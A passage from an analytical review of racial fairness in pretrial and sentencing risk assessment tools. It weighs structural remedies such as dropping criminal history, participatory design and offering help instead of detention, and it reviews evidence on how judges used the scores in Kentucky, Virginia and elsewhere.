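These cases show that technical work does not always displace reform, but they cannot show how often it does. A proper test would compare later changes in bail law, policing and social spending between places that adopted a corrected tool and similar places that did not. None of these works reports such a comparison. Without better evidence that technical work displaces reform, Ugwudike's argument supports going beyond technical repair but gives little reason to cut back on it.

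A narrower complaint, that focusing on disparity distracts from whether detention itself is just, is easier to defend. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if it had shown no racial disparity. Some people object to jailing anyone for a crime they have not committed, even if error rates are equal across groups. Stevenson and Mayson compared the harms of detention and crime by asking survey respondents to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of various crimes. They concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

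### A test for evidence that depends on injustice

If most social data reflect some injustice, rejecting all of them would leave agencies with little evidence to use. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) proposes a way to decide which evidence is most troubling. It compares two imaginary police systems. One uses past crime records to predict where to send patrols. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city, and sends officers to the scene after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where violent crime is more common because of past segregation and disinvestment. Innocent residents there suffer more needless stops under either system, but the predictive one seems less fair.

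Their explanation is that a camera would still show who committed a crime in a just society, while old crime records would lose much of their power to predict where the next one will happen. The counterfactual independence test turns this into a procedure:

1. Identify why the evidence is relevant to the outcome.
2. Ask whether that mechanism forms part of a structural injustice.
3. If it does, imagine a similar world without the injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still be relevant there.
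4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

A forecast of theft at a busy railway station passes the test because crowds and distraction would attract thieves in any society. Loi and colleagues think COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment largely fail it because past arrests and unemployment reflect structural disadvantage. A tool that considered only the current offence and any credible threats could pass.

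The test also distinguishes medical cases. If diabetes makes a drug less effective, that evidence passes even if poverty contributed to the diabetes, because the drug would work no better for a patient with diabetes in a just society. If unstable housing predicts that treatment will fail because patients miss appointments, that evidence does not pass. The hospital could also help these patients get to their appointments, for instance by providing transport.

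Nobody can observe a society without structural injustice, but Loi and colleagues argue that reasonable confidence about what would hold in one is enough. Witnesses would still recognise suspects in a just society, but a person's postcode would probably be a poor predictor of their creditworthiness.

That works for clear cases, but most risk scores mix several kinds of evidence. Youth would probably still predict reoffending in a just society, and past convictions might keep some of their predictive value. Suppose three convictions raise the predicted risk by 20 points today and would raise it by 12 in a just society. With a pass-or-fail test, it is unclear how to treat the other 8 points. Outcomes can also remain unequal when a score passes. In the diabetes example, poorer patients would still receive the scarce drug less often.

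The test is more useful for deciding how to act on a score. When evidence fails the test, Loi and colleagues urge greater caution about using it to punish or restrict people, but they consider the failure an added reason to offer help. A city might therefore hesitate to use a neighbourhood's crime records to justify extra patrols, but still use them to decide where to install street lighting or pay for community mediation.

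## Structural remedies proposed instead

A structural remedy for a biased risk score may change how police make the arrests used to train the model, who decides what the model predicts, or what happens to the people it flags, rather than changing the score itself. Some campaigners also want courts to stop using the tools.

### Reducing biased arrests at the source

Ugwudike argues that agencies should tackle racially biased arrests and similar decisions, but does not say which police practices should change. A reparations report published by the California Department of Justice proposes banning pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor violation as an excuse to look for something else, and decriminalising public disorder offences such as those on public transport. It also proposes removing some low-level crimes from police responsibility.

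A developer can give needless arrests less weight in a risk model, but preventing them also spares people the arrest itself and keeps it out of the files that judges read. However, a ban on such arrests would leave earlier ones on people's records unless the state also cleared them.

Police would lose whatever evidence of serious crime such stops uncover. A ban might also have less effect on arrest records than its supporters hope. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) points out that emergency calls largely determine where police go in big US cities, and that people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods call more often. Those residents could therefore end up with longer records even if no officer acted out of prejudice.

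### Dropping criminal history

Ugwudike wants agencies to consider removing criminal history from risk tools, both as a predictor and as the outcome the tools predict, until biased decisions stop. Ugwudike proposes the same for education and employment.

This would leave developers with few predictors. The Public Safety Assessment uses only criminal history, the current offence and age, according to California Policy Lab's *Evaluation and Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, so it would keep only the last two. If arrests and convictions could not serve as the outcome either, developers would have no label for reoffending, though they could still predict missed court dates. Taken literally, the proposal would end the prediction of reoffending, which is more than Ugwudike openly asks for.

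A milder version would keep rearrest as the label and remove past arrests from the predictors. In this invented example, 60 per cent of younger defendants and 40 per cent of older ones have no record:

| | Rearrest rate | Score from age and record | Score from age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no record | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| Younger, long record | 55% | 55% | 37% |
| Older, no record | 10% | 10% | 25% |
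| Older, long record | 35% | 35% | 25% |

At a threshold of 30 per cent, the full model flags everyone with a long record. The model without criminal history flags every younger defendant and no older ones. Removing criminal history therefore harms younger people facing their first charge and benefits older people with long records. A racial group with more young defendants would still get more flags.

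Berk and Elzarka tested a partial version on 300,000 people charged in a large US metropolitan area. They kept adult arrests likely to lead to felony charges. They discarded all juvenile arrests, as well as adult arrests for less serious crimes, such as loitering, where police have wide discretion. Their model forecast whether a person would have no new arrest, a non-violent arrest or a violent one.

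The model forecast a violent arrest for 12 per cent of both Black and white defendants. Among those with no new arrest, about 9 per cent of each group had wrongly received that forecast. The paper does not report results with the discarded arrests included, so it cannot show whether removing them produced this balance or how much it reduced accuracy.

The model's accuracy was modest. Its forecasts of no arrest were right 68 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a court that assumed nobody would be rearrested. Its forecasts of a violent arrest were right less than a quarter of the time. In a version trained only on white defendants, the three most influential predictors were age at first adult charge, past arrests for property crime and current age. The first two are measures of criminal history, so removing the model's remaining criminal-history data would probably weaken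 it considerably.

That version forecast a violent arrest for 16 per cent of Black defendants and 9 per cent of white ones. Berk and Elzarka then discounted Black defendants' records by taking the square root of each arrest count, but the share of Black defendants forecast to have a violent arrest rose to 21 per cent. They suspect this happened because the model was trained on undiscounted counts, so the result is weak evidence against discounting in general.

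Finally, they gave violent rearrests less weight in training. The paper's counts show what this did for Black defendants:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share forecast to have a violent arrest | 16% | 5% |
| Wrong forecasts of a violent arrest | 15,092 | 4,897 |
| Correct forecasts of a violent arrest | 3,762 | 1,279 |

The change removed about four wrong forecasts for every correct one it lost. The racial gap in violent forecasts shrank from 6 percentage points to less than 3, but it grew in relative terms. Black defendants had been 1.6 times as likely as white defendants to get a violent forecast, and afterwards they were twice as likely.

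Berk and Elzarka object, as Mayson does, that the violent crimes forecasts miss fall heavily on Black victims, who made up 92 per cent of the people killed in the city in 2018. This is a serious objection to discounting violent arrests, but a much weaker one to ignoring an old arrest for loitering. Also, a missed forecast leads to a crime only if a correct forecast would have led the judge to detain the person.

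### Control over data and design

Ugwudike wants a legal framework that regulates which data developers may use and how they design their models. Unlike a technical standard that companies apply to themselves, such a law could forbid a particular label or input. California already has a more limited law, SB 36, passed in 2019, which requires jurisdictions that use a pretrial tool to test its accuracy and check for disparate effects by sex, race and ethnicity.

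Legislators can also choose badly, and a mistake written into law is slow to correct. A law that covered only data would miss the bias that models can add. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used causal methods to separate the bias in the COMPAS data from the bias added by models trained on them, and found that the models increased the bias.

Ugwudike's structural audit would examine the theory behind a tool as well as its results. For instance, a tool may be based on a theory that attributes crime to individual failings and leaves out selective enforcement. Ugwudike considers Raji and colleagues' internal audit a good model, but also wants independent audits and laws that encourage agencies to act on the findings.

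Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, describes a case that shows how much such an audit might cover. A task force at the University of Southern California found that software for monitoring online exams made more errors with dark-skinned students. The communications scholar Mike Ananny, who served on it, traced the problem to the model, to the assumption that every student has a quiet room, and to the university's reliance on large classes with few staff. An audit that considered all three could have recommended a different kind of exam, where an ordinary audit might have recommended a better model. Auditors have no agreed standard for such judgements, however, so an agency can dismiss them as opinion more easily than it can dismiss an error rate.

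Ugwudike also draws on "design justice", Sasha Costanza-Chock's principle that the people a technology affects should help design it and may lead the work. Ugwudike wants public investment to give them the skills and resources they need. Participants could then influence which errors a tool weights more heavily, as stakeholders in Philadelphia did.

Consultation can also change nothing. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare pilot despite the objections of its own participation council. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did alter the risk tool that the state legislature had ordered in 2010, after years of public and internal resistance. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), those changes were one reason judges did not use the tool, and even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised the result. The commission's initial analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

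### Help instead of detention

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that even a perfect risk score could be unjust. It would satisfy both sides' tests in the COMPAS dispute, because it would make no errors. But if poverty and discrimination had led more Black defendants to reoffend, courts that followed it would still jail a larger share of them. Green therefore proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which has three steps:

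1. Ask whether group differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, the usual measures of fairness are enough.
2. Otherwise, look for reforms that reduce the differences before the decision, or reduce the harm to people who get an unfavourable one.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm would help to carry out those reforms.

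For pretrial justice, reducing the differences beforehand could mean improving access to education, welfare and affordable housing, which Green cites as ways to reduce crime. Reducing the harm could mean detaining fewer people and responding to high risk with support. Algorithms could help to find people who need that support. They could also help to clear old criminal records, as they already do in several states.

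Missed court dates are the easiest problem to address with structural remedies. According to a University of Michigan (2023) brief, most defendants who fail to appear missed a bus, could not arrange childcare or time off work, or were affected by a clerical or scheduling error. When a defendant is at high risk of missing court, the court could offer transport or a more convenient date.

Green's title refers to escaping the impossibility results. Equal base rates would allow that, but using scores to offer help only reduces the harm from errors and changes which error is harmful. If high COMPAS scores had led to help in Broward County, white defendants who were later rearrested would have missed out more often than Black ones, because a larger share of them had low scores. Still, missing out on help is usually less harmful than being jailed needlessly.

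The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Green also cites research which found that detention causes enough later offending to cancel out the crime it prevents in the short term. Support programmes have reduced reoffending in some places. This evidence doesn't show what to do about a defendant who seems likely to commit serious violence within days.

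*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a study of COMPAS, gives indirect support for looking beyond the score. It found no racial disparity in reoffending within risk groups over short follow-up periods, and suggests that factors outside the scores, possibly including housing, employment and social support, may affect reoffending over time. It recommends wider policy changes, particularly for low-risk defendants. But label bias could also contribute to any racial gap that appears over longer periods.

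### What judges did with the scores

Introducing or withdrawing a tool can change outcomes only if judges take it into account. Megan Stevenson's studies of Kentucky and Virginia are the best-known evidence on this point.

Citing Stevenson's 2018 study, The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. More than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016.

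*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) shows that the advice attached to risk scores had its own effect on bail decisions. Kentucky judges already received risk predictions when, in June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges then released these defendants without a money bail requirement about half again as often, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points, although the predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. White defendants benefited more than others with identical scores, which supports Stevenson's earlier finding.

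Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, non-violent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But sentences rose for people with higher scores, so total incarceration stayed the same. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

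Judges were often lenient towards young people with high scores, but the tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had fully followed its recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. These findings are a reason for caution about dropping criminal history, since a tool without it would rely even more on age.

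Racial disparities did not change detectably across Virginia, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

By contrast, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool's recommendations more often. These judges released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely followed the recommendations, with no difference in reoffending. The effect on racial disparities may therefore depend on what a tool recommends. Virginia's scores led to longer sentences for some people and shorter ones for others, whereas the judges in this study differed mainly in how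 readily they accepted advice to release.

Reviews have found little evidence that risk tools create new racial disparities, but the studies behind them are often weak. *Man and machine* (2026) cites one such review of 21 articles, which noted that good research was scarce. A brief from UMass Chan Medical School adds that studies may find no effect because judges never received the scores or did not use them. A trial in Utah, reported in *Triage Score* (2026), can address some of these problems because it assigned the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations to cases at random and recorded all the information that judges had.

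### Bans and withdrawals

In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a US reform group that had encouraged courts to adopt risk tools, withdrew its support for them. It proposed replacing more arrests with citations, holding detention hearings only for a limited number of serious charges, with arguments from both sides, and providing community support for people's needs.

Around the same time, the Ohio Supreme Court voted on whether to keep a requirement that the state's judges receive pretrial risk assessments. Chief Justice Maureen O'Connor was one of only two justices who voted to keep it. She told The Appeal that the tools are no substitute for a judge's discretion, and that the claimed bias arises because minority defendants may have more past convictions. Structural critics would reply that those convictions are not a neutral measure.

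Some places merely replaced one tool with another. Spokane County, Washington, abandoned its own tool because of software problems and planned to adopt the Public Safety Assessment, The Spokesman-Review reported. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, was already using a risk tool when it adopted the same assessment in 2014, so MDRC's evaluation of the change could not show what happens when a court first starts using a tool.

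There is little evidence on whether racial disparities in arrests changed after Los Angeles dropped PredPol and Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing. Jabri's findings on PredPol suggest that withdrawing the forecasts could narrow some of these disparities, unless officers kept patrolling the same places.

Withdrawing a court's tool does not remove criminal history from the decision. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who departed from the tool's recommendations often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that judges in New York City do not follow the assessments' recommendations and are not consistent across races.

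*Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A court that stopped using the algorithm would lose a check on the weaker judges, and it may not know in advance which ones they are.

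### Whether anyone knows which reforms would work

Berk and Elzarka's main objection to the structural programme is that nobody knows which reforms would achieve social justice, or whether governments could carry them out quickly and honestly. If we did know, they write, rejecting all risk assessment "might have some merit", but meanwhile courts have to decide thousands of cases.

A bail reform in Massachusetts that did not involve an algorithm shows that this worry is reasonable. In 2017 the state began requiring judges to consider what defendants could afford when setting bail. Shang reports that the percentage of white people held before trial then fell by 40 per cent, while the percentage of Black people fell by only 3.1 per cent.

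But Berk and Elzarka judge algorithms by whether they improve on current practice, while they judge structural reforms by whether they would bring full social justice. If reforms were also compared with current practice, ending detention for minor charges could be worthwhile even if it left most inequality in place.

Green accepts that there is no general blueprint, but argues that reformers should choose changes that are desirable, would work if adopted, and have a realistic chance of adoption. Each change should also do some good on its own. Green argues that governments can change the decision itself, so they don't have to choose between a flawed algorithm and a flawed judge. For example, when an officer issues a citation instead of making an arrest, there is no bail decision, so neither a judge nor an algorithm has to predict what the person will do.
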